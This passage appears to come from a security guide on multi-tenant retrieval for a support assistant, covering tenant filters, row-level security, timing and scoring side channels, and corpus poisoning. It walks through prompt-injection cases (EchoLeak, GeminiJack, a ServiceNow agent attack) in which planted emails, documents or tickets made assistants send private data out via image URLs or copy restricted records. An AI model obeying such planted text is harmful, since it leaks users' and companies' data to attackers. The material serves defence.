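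If the company later lets the assistant send emails, it should apply a rule like ROPE's to the recipient. The address would have to come from the employee's request or the customer's account record, never from the text of a ticket or a web page.

| Design | What it stops | What still gets through | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact public URLs, as in ChatGPT | Private data written into a URL | Injections on public pages; small leaks through the choice of page | A crawler without access to user data, and a check in every app |
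| URLs already in the conversation, as in Anthropic's fetch tool | Private data in a URL the model makes up | Injections on pages; leaks through links an attacker has planted | Control over which texts can add links |
| Chrome's Agent Origin Sets (full design) | Reading or acting on unrelated sites; text in unrelated frames | Harm on a site that the task needs | A model's judgement of which sites are relevant |
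| ceLLMate | Actions the task does not need, even on a permitted site | Misuse of a permitted action, such as a secret in a comment | A complete sitemap from each website |
| SOPGuard | Unapproved copying of data from one origin to another | Leaks and unwanted actions within one origin | The model's tracing of its sources, and the user's answers |
| ROPE | Recipients, account numbers and similar values that an attacker supplies | Harmful text sent to a legitimate recipient; misleading replies | Authenticated senders, protected records and a full list of sensitive parameters |
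| SPIDES | Account actions influenced by untrusted text, and private data sent to the wrong origin | Harm from wrong labels; private data sent to the wrong person on a permitted site | Labels from website operators, and the user's answers |

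## Filtering retrieval by tenant

The support assistant's other source is a store of 100,000 chunks from 40 customers, and the web restrictions do not apply to it. The retriever searches this store for almost every question, and a tenant filter has to limit each search to the 2,500 chunks of the customer who is asking.

### Why a good match may be a forbidden one

Most retrievers compare vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The retriever converts the question in the same way and looks for the chunks with the nearest vectors. The similarity score depends only on the text of the question and the chunk, so a chunk scores the same whichever tenant owns it. Keyword search also ignores ownership, because it scores matching words.

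The 40 customers use the same software and run into the same faults, so one customer's ticket about a failed import may read almost exactly like another's. If relevance does not depend on the tenant, each result has a 1 in 40 chance of belonging to the customer who asked. Without a filter, 88% of five-chunk searches would then return nothing from that customer, and nearly everything in the context would be other companies' data.

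Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, give the condition that secure retrieval has to meet:

```
results(q, u) = { d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ  and  P(u, d) = permit }
```

Here `q` is the question, `u` the user, `D` the whole store and `θ` a relevance threshold. `P` is the access policy, which returns permit or deny for each user-document pair. Both conditions must hold, so even a perfect match is excluded if the policy denies it.

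Most retrievers return a fixed number of chunks, such as the best five, so the order of filtering and ranking matters. Filtering first gives the model the best five permitted chunks, or all of them if there are fewer. Choosing the best five overall and then removing the forbidden ones is also secure if the removal happens before the chunks reach the model, but it may leave none, even when permitted chunks exist.

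A tenant filter checks only the user's company, so it lets every employee of a customer search all of that customer's documents, including its contracts. If only some employees may read the contracts, each chunk also needs a label for the groups that may see it, and the filter has to check both the tenant and group labels.

### Building the filter

When a document enters the store, the ingestion software records its owner and copies that label to every chunk. The software should take the owner from the account or connection that delivered the document, because if it used the text or file name, whoever wrote the document could choose whose search results it appears in. It should reject any document that arrives without an owner. Arceo and Narsing's security claims assume that nobody can change the label later.

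When a question arrives, the software has to establish which tenant is asking. It should read this from the authenticated session, the record that the login system creates when a user signs in, and never from anything the model writes. If the search tool had a `tenant` parameter for the model to fill in, an injection could make the model enter another customer's name, and so could an ordinary mistake. The model should be able to supply only the search text:

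```
function search_documents(text, session):      # the model supplies only text
    tenant = session.tenant                    # set at login
    refuse if tenant is empty

    chunks = index.search(vector = embed(text),
                          where  = (tenant_id equals tenant),
                          limit  = 5)

    for each chunk in chunks:
        refuse and raise an alarm if chunk.tenant_id is not tenant
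    return chunks
```

The final loop should never find anything, but it catches the error if the index applies the filter wrongly or a later code change drops the condition. Arceo and Narsing's software, OGX, also checks the results after every search, even where the index has already filtered them.

A model can usefully choose some filters, such as a date range or a product name. The software should add these to the tenant condition so that they can only narrow the results. It should also pass them to the database as separate values, as parameterised queries do, so that no value can change the condition.

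The filter has to run on a machine the operator controls. Arceo and Narsing compared an agent loop on the client (the user's side) with one on the server. With the filter on, neither leaked anything, but the client-side version was secure only because the client called the filtered search. A modified client could call an unfiltered one. Moving the whole loop to the server added about three seconds to each answer in their tests, which did not stream partial answers. An operator could avoid most of that delay by keeping the loop on the client, as long as the document store refuses every search without a valid session.

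*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate between the assistant and the document store, which the assistant cannot reach any other way. The gate applies a policy that an accountable person or body has written. It never reads the text of the request, so no wording can influence its decision.

### Five designs

| Design | How it separates tenants | Effect on search | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
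| Separate indexes | Each tenant has its own index, ideally with its own credentials | Searches only the tenant's chunks | The software opens the wrong index, or one credential opens all of them |
| Namespaces | One index service holds a named partition for each tenant | Searches only the tenant's chunks | The software names the wrong partition or none |
| Filter pushdown | The search itself skips chunks with another tenant's label | Full results if the index handles filters well | A developer forgets the condition in one query |
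| Row-level security | The database adds the tenant condition to every query | Depends on how the database plans the query | The software logs in with an account that the policy does not bind |
| Post-filtering | The software searches everything, then drops other tenants' chunks | Often returns too few chunks, or none | Another component reads the results before the filter does |

Separate indexes for each tenant are the easiest design to check, because a search can only return chunks stored in that tenant's index. They also make it simpler to delete a tenant's data when they leave. Running 40 indexes is manageable, but running 40,000 may not be. Tenants can still share one language model, because only the text in its context needs separating.

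Separate indexes are only as secure as the credentials that control access to them. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that gives each department of an organisation its own model instance and vector store. The design withstood 92% of 55 attack tests, and the researchers traced the remaining risk to misconfigured credentials and shared logging. If the support company's software uses one master key for all 40 indexes, a bug that selects the wrong index is as serious as a missing filter. Giving each session a key that opens only its own customer's index fixes this.

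Filter pushdown keeps one index and applies the tenant condition during the search, so only permitted chunks can fill the five places. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that support it, and name pgvector (an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL), Qdrant and Milvus.

A database that supports filters may still return too few results. Large vector indexes are usually approximate. They link each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows those links towards the question without comparing every vector. If 39 of every 40 chunks along the way belong to other tenants, the search may stop before it finds five permitted ones. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites research showing that filters break the assumptions behind the recall of approximate indexes. In pgvector, for example, the database may apply the filter only after the approximate index has proposed its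 candidates, which amounts to post-filtering. Newer versions can continue scanning until enough rows pass the filter.

An exact search avoids the problem for a small tenant. Comparing a question with 2,500 vectors takes a modern processor a few milliseconds at most, so the support company doesn't need an approximate index for any of its customers.

Retrievers that follow links between documents need a further check. In graph retrieval, the software starts from a matching chunk and moves to others that mention the same product or person. A chunk the tenant is allowed to see may lead to another tenant's document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission again at every hop.

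Researchers have also tried building the policy into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) reviews schemes that transform each tenant's vectors differently, for instance by rotating them, so that a question matches only documents transformed in the same way. The search then depends less on labels. But keeping tenants apart in the results does not by itself keep the stored data secret, so an operator should not treat transformed vectors as encrypted.

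### How many chunks post-filtering loses

Post-filtering is tempting because it works with any index and takes only a few lines of code. Since it removes some of the retrieved chunks, developers usually fetch more than they need, for example 25 to end up with five.

In the support store, one customer owns 2.5% of the chunks. If relevance does not depend on the tenant, the 25 nearest chunks include an average of 25 × 0.025, or about 0.6, of the customer's own. The chance that all 25 belong to other customers is 0.975²⁵, or about 53%, so more than half of all questions would reach the model with no documents.

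| Chunks fetched | Customer's own, on average | Searches with none | Searches with at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | 53% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% | 11% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.6% | 56% |
| 460 | 11.5 | Almost none | 99% |

To find five permitted chunks almost every time, the software has to fetch about 460 and discard about 450. The number it has to fetch depends on the customer's share of the store. If the company doubles its customers to 80, the software has to fetch about twice as many chunks, even if nothing about the first 40 customers has changed.

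Real questions are usually less extreme. An employee's question that names a server will match that customer's own notes far better than anyone else's, while a general question about failed imports comes close to the assumption. So the losses occur mainly with common problems, where other customers have written the most similar text. The assistant may tell the employee that it found nothing, even though the customer's own tickets contain the answer.

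When the filter runs after the search, the number of results can also reveal information about other tenants. A customer's chunk drops out only when enough chunks from other tenants are nearer to the question, so an unexpectedly empty result is a hint that other tenants have written about the subject. Filtering inside the search prevents both the missing results and this leak.

### What Arceo and Narsing measured

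Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested their filter in OGX, which is open-source software, and presented the results at a conference in May 2026. The store contained 300 synthetic documents, 100 for each of three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), with some overlap in subject. They sent 300 probes in which a user of one tenant asked for another tenant's documents, such as a finance user looking for engineering documents.

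The filter reduced the share of probes that returned at least one chunk from another tenant from 98–100% to zero. The unfiltered rate does not measure how often ordinary questions leak, because every probe asked for forbidden material, which a search engine that works well should find. In a separate test, which used artificial vectors to make different tenants' documents about 95% similar, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked.

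The researchers also sent 90 "prompt injection" probes, using techniques such as claiming to be someone else or pretending to debug the system. Without the filter, 80% retrieved another tenant's data when the agent loop ran on the client, and 62% did when it ran on the server. With the filter, all 90 failed. The probes were queries that a malicious user typed to get other tenants' data, so the result shows that the wording of a query cannot change the filter. None of the probes was an instruction planted in a document, so the result doesn't cover injections already in the tenant's own chunks.

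The filtered search path took about 19 milliseconds longer. Checking the user's login with a separate server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store about 5 and evaluating the policy less than 1. A user would not notice this delay, because a small model on the researchers' own graphics processor needed about 450 milliseconds to answer, and models reached over an API needed three to seven seconds.

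Filtering after the search mainly reduced recall. The researchers used sqlite-vec, a database extension that they describe as lacking pushdown, and fetched five times as many chunks as they needed. They measured Recall@5, the share of the five expected chunks that were returned.

| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 with post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

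With pushdown, the paper reports a recall of 1.000 at every store size. The tenant's share of the store explains the fall in recall without pushdown better than the store's size does. All four values match the arithmetic for a tenant with 20 chunks in total, which is 20% of the smallest store and 0.04% of the largest. If relevance did not depend on the tenant, a customer with 2.5% of the support store would have a Recall@5 of about 0.125 at any store size, which is much better than 0.002 but still useless. An operator should therefore estimate recall for the smallest tenant, who loses the most.

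Filtering raised Precision@5, the share of returned chunks that were relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433, probably because it returned fewer chunks. An index containing only the tenant's own documents scored 0.200, although it ranked a relevant chunk first every time, as the filtered search did. A tenant filter is worth having for security, whether or not it improves the answers.

### Letting the database apply the condition

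With filter pushdown, every query in the program has to include the tenant condition. Row-level security moves that condition into the database. An administrator attaches a policy to the table of chunks, and the database applies it to every query that reads the table, even if the developer left out the tenant condition.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of storing and filtering 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. The first kept vectors and labels in separate tables and combined them in application code, to imitate a separate vector database. The second kept everything in one PostgreSQL table and filtered inside the query. Across 1,000 queries, the first leaked another tenant's data in 0.2% of them and the second in none.

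The difference is only two queries, and a system that leaked at a rate of 0.2% would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about 14% of the time. The 0.2% also comes from simulated bugs in the application's filter, so it depends on how often the researchers made the filter fail. The design is a stronger argument than the measurement, because a bug in application code cannot omit a condition that the database adds.

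However, the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print filters by tenant with an ordinary `WHERE` condition, which the application has to write each time and a developer could leave out. To get the protection they claim, an operator has to define a row-level security policy. The retriever must then log in with an ordinary database account, because PostgreSQL does not apply policies to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner. Programs often reuse one database connection for many users, so the software must also set the tenant at the start of each transaction. Otherwise, one customer's question may run with the previous customer's identity.

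The single table was also faster, with a median of 0.46 milliseconds for a search filtered by tenant and category, compared with 1.77 milliseconds for the split arrangement. Budigi and Sirigiri measured speed and leakage but not recall, so the test does not show whether the faster search still found the best chunks.

### Letting a language model decide who may ask

Some companies don't have clean labels and want a model to judge access from a description of each role. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts and a few examples, without training. One language model checked each question against the user's role and later checked the answer. The software also added the role to the search text to favour suitable documents.

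The test set used Dungeons & Dragons spells, each restricted to certain character classes. The system should have blocked 261 of the 389 questions. ARBITER's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken blocks, was 0.89 with the best of four models. A static filter that compared the role with the document's label scored 0.93, using the same model to write the answers.

The gap is wider on forbidden questions, which matter most. Going by the published precision and recall, ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 and the static version about 5. Those 5 were probably not comparison errors, since the model sometimes answered from its own knowledge of the game and the search sometimes missed the relevant document. The model should answer from its own knowledge much less often when the documents are private tickets it has never seen.

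A trained filter has a related weakness when questions leave out identifying details. The filter in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025) decides whether each question is too sensitive to send to an outside model. It caught 99.01% of sensitive questions when they named the project concerned, but only 74.35% when the test also included questions without project names. A human expert caught 76.44% on that broader test, so the questions probably lacked the information needed to classify them. The login system already records which tenant a user belongs to, so using a model to work that out would introduce avoidable errors.

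### Wrong and missing labels

Every design depends on each chunk being labeled with the correct owner. If a chunk carries the wrong customer's label, the filter lets that customer retrieve it with no sign of an error. Suppose that 1% of the chunks in the support store carry another customer's label, spread evenly across customers. Each customer's 2,500 searchable chunks would include about 25 from other companies, and about 5% of searches that return five chunks would contain at least one of them. Real errors are likely to come in batches, for example when someone imports a whole archive under the wrong account, so a few customers would see many chunks from other companies.

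A missing label does less harm if the software blocks the document. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested the opposite setting, in which the software admits unlabeled documents. Filtering before the search kept restricted text out of the answers when the labels were complete. After they removed 12.5% of the labels in a store of 192 documents, the models copied passages from restricted documents in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases, roughly the share of labels that was missing.

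A filter that excludes chunks without a tenant label would hide some of a customer's own documents. Someone will eventually report this, but a customer may not realise that a document is missing from a search, so the ingestion software should count unlabelled chunks and alert the operator.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. One paper they discuss found that defences for graph retrieval remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were wrong at random. They also noticed that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission labels.

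Labels can also go out of date. If the company keeps permissions in one database and copies them into a vector index, someone whose access has ended can keep searching until the index is updated. In Budigi and Sirigiri's split arrangement, the gap between the two updates averaged 3.54 milliseconds, but both tables were in the same PostgreSQL system. With a nightly copying job, the gap could last up to a day. Storing labels and vectors together and updating them in one transaction removes the gap.

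The software should let only a few named staff accounts use a label that opens a document to every tenant. The support company might mark its own manuals "shared" so that all 40 customers can search them, but a ticket marked "shared" by mistake would also be visible to all 40.

Deleted chunks can also remain in the index after their labels are gone. Many vector indexes hide a deleted entry and remove it only when someone rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues describe research in which an attacker with access to the index partly reconstructed the text of such entries from their vectors. Rebuilding the index, or deleting it when a customer leaves, removes the hidden entries.

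### Components that read the results too early

Arceo and Narsing's post-filter leaked nothing, but Liu and colleagues cite a study in which searching first and checking permission afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The difference probably comes from what happens between the search and the check. Many retrievers pass their first results to a reranker, a second model that sorts them more carefully, and some agents summarise results before another component checks them. If either step happens before the permission check, a model reads other tenants' documents, and the summary may retain their content.

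*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* cites the resulting rule that the permission check must come before any learned component. In the support assistant, the check must run before both the reranker and the main model. The embedding model in the search function above is an exception and can run before the check, because it processes only the user's own question at that point.

### Shared caches and conversation memory

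A correct filter protects the search but not copies of the results stored elsewhere. To save money, an operator may cache finished answers and reuse them for similar questions. If all tenants share one cache, one tenant can receive an answer that the assistant wrote from another's contracts, without any search taking place. Operators can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each tenant, and for each permission group if employees have different rights.

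Model servers also cache intermediate calculations for text they have recently processed, so that a second request with the same beginning runs faster. If tenants share this cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same beginning, although sharing the cache does not give tenants each other's text. Operators should ask their provider whether it shares this cache between accounts. An operator whose 40 customers all use the same account has to separate their caches itself, or share only the part of the context that contains no customer data, such as the system prompt.

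Conversation memory is a third copy of tenant data, since an agent may keep earlier chunks in its context for many turns or write notes for later sessions. Arceo and Narsing warn that permissions can change in the meantime, and recommend storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking authorisation at every turn. If a consultant works for two of the support company's customers, the agent has to start a new conversation with an empty context each time the consultant switches between them.

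*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* extends the check to an agent's long-term notes. Its method identifies participants using the identities that the messaging system supplies, rather than a setting that someone has to maintain. Rules based on where information came from then apply to anything the agent derives from it, so a summary of a restricted contract should carry the contract's restriction.

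Deleting memory helps, but deletion can fail. Zhang and colleagues built a burn-after-use mechanism that destroys a conversation's context when the session ends. In 72 tests across client, server and cache, it succeeded 76.75% of the time on average. When deletion fails, labelling the surviving data with its tenant gives some protection. Logs need the same label, because a log of the model's full input contains every chunk that the filter allowed through.

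### What response times and scores can reveal

A database may return only permitted rows and still reveal something about the others. Espiritu and Cash (2026) examined two common cases in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*.

Row-level security in PostgreSQL can leak information about hidden rows through query timing. For speed, the database may use an index to find the rows that match a user's search and apply the policy only to those. The policy correctly removes the hidden rows, but checking them takes time, so a query that matched hidden rows runs slightly longer than one that matched nothing. Earlier researchers had used this timing difference to test whether a particular value existed. Espiritu and Cash showed that someone who can run flexible searches can recover entire hidden records.

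PostgreSQL can be made to apply the policy first, but it then often has to read the whole table for every query. Giving each tenant its own table or index avoids the trade-off, since there are no other tenants' rows to check.

The second case concerns the keyword search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. They give rare words more weight, and calculate rarity from all the documents in the index, including those the user isn't allowed to see. The score of a customer's own document therefore depends partly on what other customers have written. Espiritu and Cash used this to recover words from hidden documents and, in some cases, approximate passages. Hiding the scores helps, although the order of results can still reveal some information. Giving each tenant a separate index solves the problem, because the word counts then cover only that tenant's documents.

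Espiritu works at MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading peer-reviewed conference, and the causes are well documented. The attacks only work if the attacker can choose a query's conditions, such as ranges or the first letters of a word. An employee who types a question to the support assistant cannot do that, because the search function always sends the same kind of query. The risk would grow if a developer gave the agent a tool for writing its own database queries, because an injection could then make the agent send the attacker's queries.

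For 40 customers with 2,500 chunks each, one index per customer removes most of these problems with little overhead. Each search covers only that customer's chunks, can be exact, and uses word counts from that customer alone. The company still has to choose the index based on the session, give each session a key that opens only that index, and keep caches, logs and conversation memory separate for each customer.

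## Planted documents that pass the tenant filter

With one index per customer, a document that one customer plants cannot reach another customer's assistant. A tenant filter gives no other protection against injection, because it lets through anything an outsider places in the victim's own store.

An attacker can usually plant text in a tenant's documents without a break-in, because companies invite outsiders to submit text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists support tickets and product reviews among the legitimate channels an attacker can use. The attacker can plant the text long before anyone retrieves it. One document can then affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a check on what users type will miss it.

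| Route | Who can use it | How the text enters the store |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | The retriever searches employees' mailboxes |
| Support ticket or web form | Anyone who finds the form | The company's software saves each submission as a record |
| Shared file or calendar invitation | Anyone with an account on the same office service | The item appears among the employee's own files or events |
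| Upload | Job applicants, suppliers, customers | The software attaches the file to a record and indexes it |
| Crawled page | Anyone who can write on the page | A crawler copies the page into the store |
| Log entry | Anyone who can send a request to the company's servers | The server records details that the visitor's software supplied |

Tenable found that an outsider could put a prompt injection in the User-Agent field of a web request. The server logged the field, and Google's Gemini Cloud Assist later read it while summarising the log. An operator who indexes logs should treat every field that a visitor controls as text written by outsiders.

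### Three documented cases

**EchoLeak.** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mailbox, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported that an outsider could steal data from it with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Copilot retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question. Instructions in the email made Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its reply, and the employee's browser sent that data out when it requested the image. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything.

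Ravia calls the cause an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it. Copilot was allowed to retrieve both for that employee, so an access check would have passed. The email was long and covered many workplace topics. If the software splits such an email into chunks, each chunk can match a different question.

Three safeguards behind the search also failed. Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag the email, which read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI. The filter that removed links from replies recognised one link format but not another. The list of hosts from which the browser could load images included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any URL given to it, and this service passed the data to the attacker. To fix the last two failures, the software should check every URL in the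 finished reply, whatever its format, and the operator should remove any listed host that fetches other addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it and customers did not need to act. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft also began removing some links and images from incoming mail, and reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot in certain contexts. Administrators had no such option when Aim's researchers found the flaw, and Ravia says that no setting could have prevented the attack.

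GeminiJack was a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's email, calendars and documents. Noma, which also found the expired domain on Salesforce's list, reported it in mid-2025. An outsider could share a document about budgets with an employee, who would get no notification. When any employee later asked Gemini about budgets, it retrieved the document and followed the instructions hidden there, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. An email or a calendar invitation worked too.

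The instructions could make Gemini run further searches, such as for documents containing the word "salary", and send the results out through an image address. The attacker could therefore reach far more than the few documents retrieved for the employee's question. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma on the cause, which is that an administrator chooses the data sources once and every user's query can search them from then on. If one of those sources is a mailbox, the searches also cover whatever strangers have sent to it.

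Google confirmed Noma's account and had resolved the flaw by November 2025. It separated Vertex AI Search, a related search product with the same weakness, from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both work with their retrieval systems. A Noma researcher told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details (*Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*), so customers cannot tell whether Gemini now treats an outsider's document differently from a colleague's. Customers can connect fewer sources and leave out files that outsiders own.

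Companies use ServiceNow's software for support tickets and internal records, and its Now Assist agents can ask one another for help. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created an account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's, then filed a ticket with instructions in its description field. When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, it called on a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the text of a restricted ticket into Costello's own, where he could read it, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

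AppOmni traces the theft to configuration. The agents run with the rights of the user who starts them, even when someone else wrote the text they read. By default, agents on the same channel form a team and can find one another. The stolen text never left ServiceNow, so a host allowlist would not have stopped the theft. When operators list the tools that can send data, they should include any tool that writes to a place an outsider can read.

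AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends two changes that don't require the product. Tools that edit records or send email should need a user's approval for each action, and administrators should split agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on one that edits records. Administrators should also check that `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` is still `false`, its default, because setting it to `true` can remove the approval step.

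ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that the feature was still on by default. Costello wants it to be off until customers turn it on. He acknowledges that human approval undercuts the automation customers pay for.

A tenant filter would have passed the planted text in all three cases, because it belonged to the organisation whose agent read it.

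### How few planted passages are enough

A planted document still has to rank among the few chunks that a search returns. Researchers have measured how much text this takes in studies of corpus poisoning, which means adding documents to a store to change a model's answers.

In the best-known early result, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an attacker who could not see inside the retriever chose a question and a false answer, then added five short texts to a store of 2,681,468. On a set of real search questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The planted texts' tiny share of the store matters little, because five texts written for one question can fill most of the places in the results. Rewording the question and screening for unnatural text did not stop the attack.

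Later attacks use fewer planted documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *DenialRAG* (2026) allow the attacker only one per question. *DenialRAG* argues that this is the realistic case, since an outsider can often edit one public paragraph or one entry in a knowledge base but cannot coordinate several. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) also planted one document for each of 3,452 questions. It found that success generally declined as the store grew, because each planted document competed with more documents.

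Given that finding, a tenant filter probably makes an attack from inside the customer's own store slightly easier, although the filter is still necessary. When the support company narrows a search from 100,000 chunks to one customer's 2,500, it also removes the other 39 customers' tickets about the same fault, which might have outranked a planted ticket.

Planting more documents can even work against the attacker. *CamoDocs* (2026) placed 1,000 documents, ten for each of 100 questions, among 5,233,329, or about 0.019% of the store. When the researchers raised the number per question, the planted documents clustered more tightly, and a defence that looks for clusters of similar texts could remove them more easily. Such a defence would find no cluster if the attacker planted only one document.

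These studies mostly measure wrong answers, but the larger worry with an agent is what it does next. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* also tested this and found that a single optimised text, once retrieved, consistently let the attacker control the system. The results included tool misuse and execution of the attacker's code. A planted document can also do harm when the model ignores its instructions, because a document that closely resembles the question may push genuine evidence out of the results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this loss of evidence separately from whether the model follows the planted instructions.

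*TriShieldRAG* (2026) checks documents when they enter the store, when a search returns them and when the model writes its answer. Across 100 questions, it cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%, but the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The last two checks also recover the right answer only while planted documents are a minority of the results. If a search returns five chunks, three planted ones break that condition, and anyone can plant that many by filing tickets.

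In such results, "protecting retrieval" can mean several things. Liu and colleagues sorted 118 papers by what each experiment measured, and separated blocking unauthorised documents from resisting planted ones. A product that does well on one measure may do nothing for the other. Most of the evaluations used attackers who did not adapt.

### A filter on who wrote each chunk

The operator can add a second filter based on provenance, meaning who wrote a text and how it reached the store. Ingestion software should record both for every chunk, taking them, like the tenant label, from the account or channel that delivered the text. An email's sender address is easy to forge, so the software should rely on the mail server's authentication result. If the software cannot establish who wrote a chunk, it should label it as written by an outsider.

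Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into tiers of trust and answering each question from a single tier. The assistant would use internal documents by default and outsiders' text only when the user explicitly asks for it. It would never use a stranger's email to answer a question about an internal project, so EchoLeak would have failed at the first step. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, and they do not expect the filter to prevent every such attack. A user who asks for a summary of the stranger's email still brings its instructions into the context, and the filter does not stop a browser from loading an image.

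The filter therefore works best with a rule about tools. While outsiders' text is in the context, the software should switch off every tool that can send data. The search function for the support assistant needs only a few more lines:

```
function search_documents(text, session):      # the model supplies only text
    tenant = session.tenant                    # set at login
    refuse if tenant is empty

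    writers = ["staff"]
    if session.include_outsiders:              # set by the employee, not the model
        switch_off(session, SENDING_TOOLS)     # until a new conversation starts
        add "outsider" to writers

    return index.search(vector = embed(text),
                        where  = (tenant_id equals tenant)
                                 and (writer is in writers),
                        limit  = 5)
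```

The earlier version's final check of the tenant label on each result should stay, and it should cover the writer label too. The software switches the tools off before the search, so the model cannot open a page once it has read a ticket. The tools have to stay off for the rest of the conversation because the ticket stays in the context.

The employee can set `include_outsiders` with a button marked "search tickets", or the software can set it when the question contains a ticket number. A small model could also set it, provided its only input is the employee's question. The assistant must not set it after it has started reading documents, since a planted document could contain instructions to turn it on.

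A label that separates staff from outsiders would not have caught the ServiceNow attack, because Costello's test account belonged to an ordinary user of the same system. No filter could have excluded the planted ticket either, because the agent's task was to read it. In such cases, protection depends entirely on limiting the agent's tools. An operator could also give the agent only the access rights of whoever wrote the text it is reading, which would have kept it from opening the restricted ticket. But an agent reading a stranger's ticket would then have no access to the company's own notes, which it may need to solve the problem.

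### Text that loses its label

Few vector databases help with planted documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that they often carry little information about trust, and argues for keeping provenance through every step from ingestion to the written answer. Any step that produces new text from old can lose the record of where the old text came from.

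*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several defences on LightRAG, a retriever that stores chunks of documents along with short, model-written descriptions of the people, things and relationships in them. The most effective defence excluded every document whose fingerprint was not on an approved list, without assessing what the document said. With this defence in place, no planted chunk reached the model. The attacks that still succeeded all came through descriptions generated from the planted documents during indexing.

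The same gap hid a drawback of the filter. When the researchers added a genuine amendment that was not on the approved list, excluding it did not harm the answers, because its wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 cases, and through chunks in none. A filter without this gap would have kept the amendment out. It cannot distinguish a planted new document from a legitimate one, and people who look up building rules need new amendments most of all.

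The fix is to apply the filter during indexing as well as retrieval. If software writes a summary or description from several texts, the result should carry the label of the least trusted one. The simplest arrangement is to build one graph from staff documents and another from everything else.

People can lose the label too, for example when an employee pastes a stranger's ticket into a configuration note and it becomes staff text. Email replies often quote the original message automatically, so the ingestion software should remove quoted text before it labels a reply. It is safer for an employee to write up a ticket's solution in their own words than to read the ticket and approve it for the trusted store, because readers are poor at spotting planted text. In *SilentRetrieval*'s test, people flagged 14.7% of planted documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of harmless ones, and the difference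 was not statistically significant.

Passing the label to the model is a weaker alternative to filtering. The LightRAG paper cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a simple note on each document's credibility was the best defence they tested against false information. Such a note may well help a model choose between conflicting facts, but it is much less reliable for stopping the model from following an instruction, given how little role labels affected the models that Ye and colleagues examined.

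### One customer's tickets

One customer of the support company has 2,500 chunks, and 600 of them come from tickets that anyone can file through a public form. The other 1,900 come from configuration notes, contracts and other documents that the customer's staff wrote.

With only a tenant filter, every search covers all 2,500 chunks. If relevance does not depend on who wrote a chunk, five results include 1.2 ticket chunks on average, and 75% of searches return at least one. Searches about faults will return ticket chunks more often, because people describe faults in tickets. These averages don't limit an attacker, because a ticket written to match a common question about imports will rank highly for that question.

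Adding the provenance filter gives the assistant two ways of working:

| | Tenant filter alone | Tenant and provenance filters, ordinary question | Tenant and provenance filters, question about tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks the search covers | 2,500 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| Chunks from tickets anyone can file | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Page fetches, and links and images in replies | On | On | Off |
| What a planted ticket can still do | Mislead the employee, or send out anything the search can reach if the company has overlooked a way out | Nothing, unless staff copied its text into another document | Mislead the employee |

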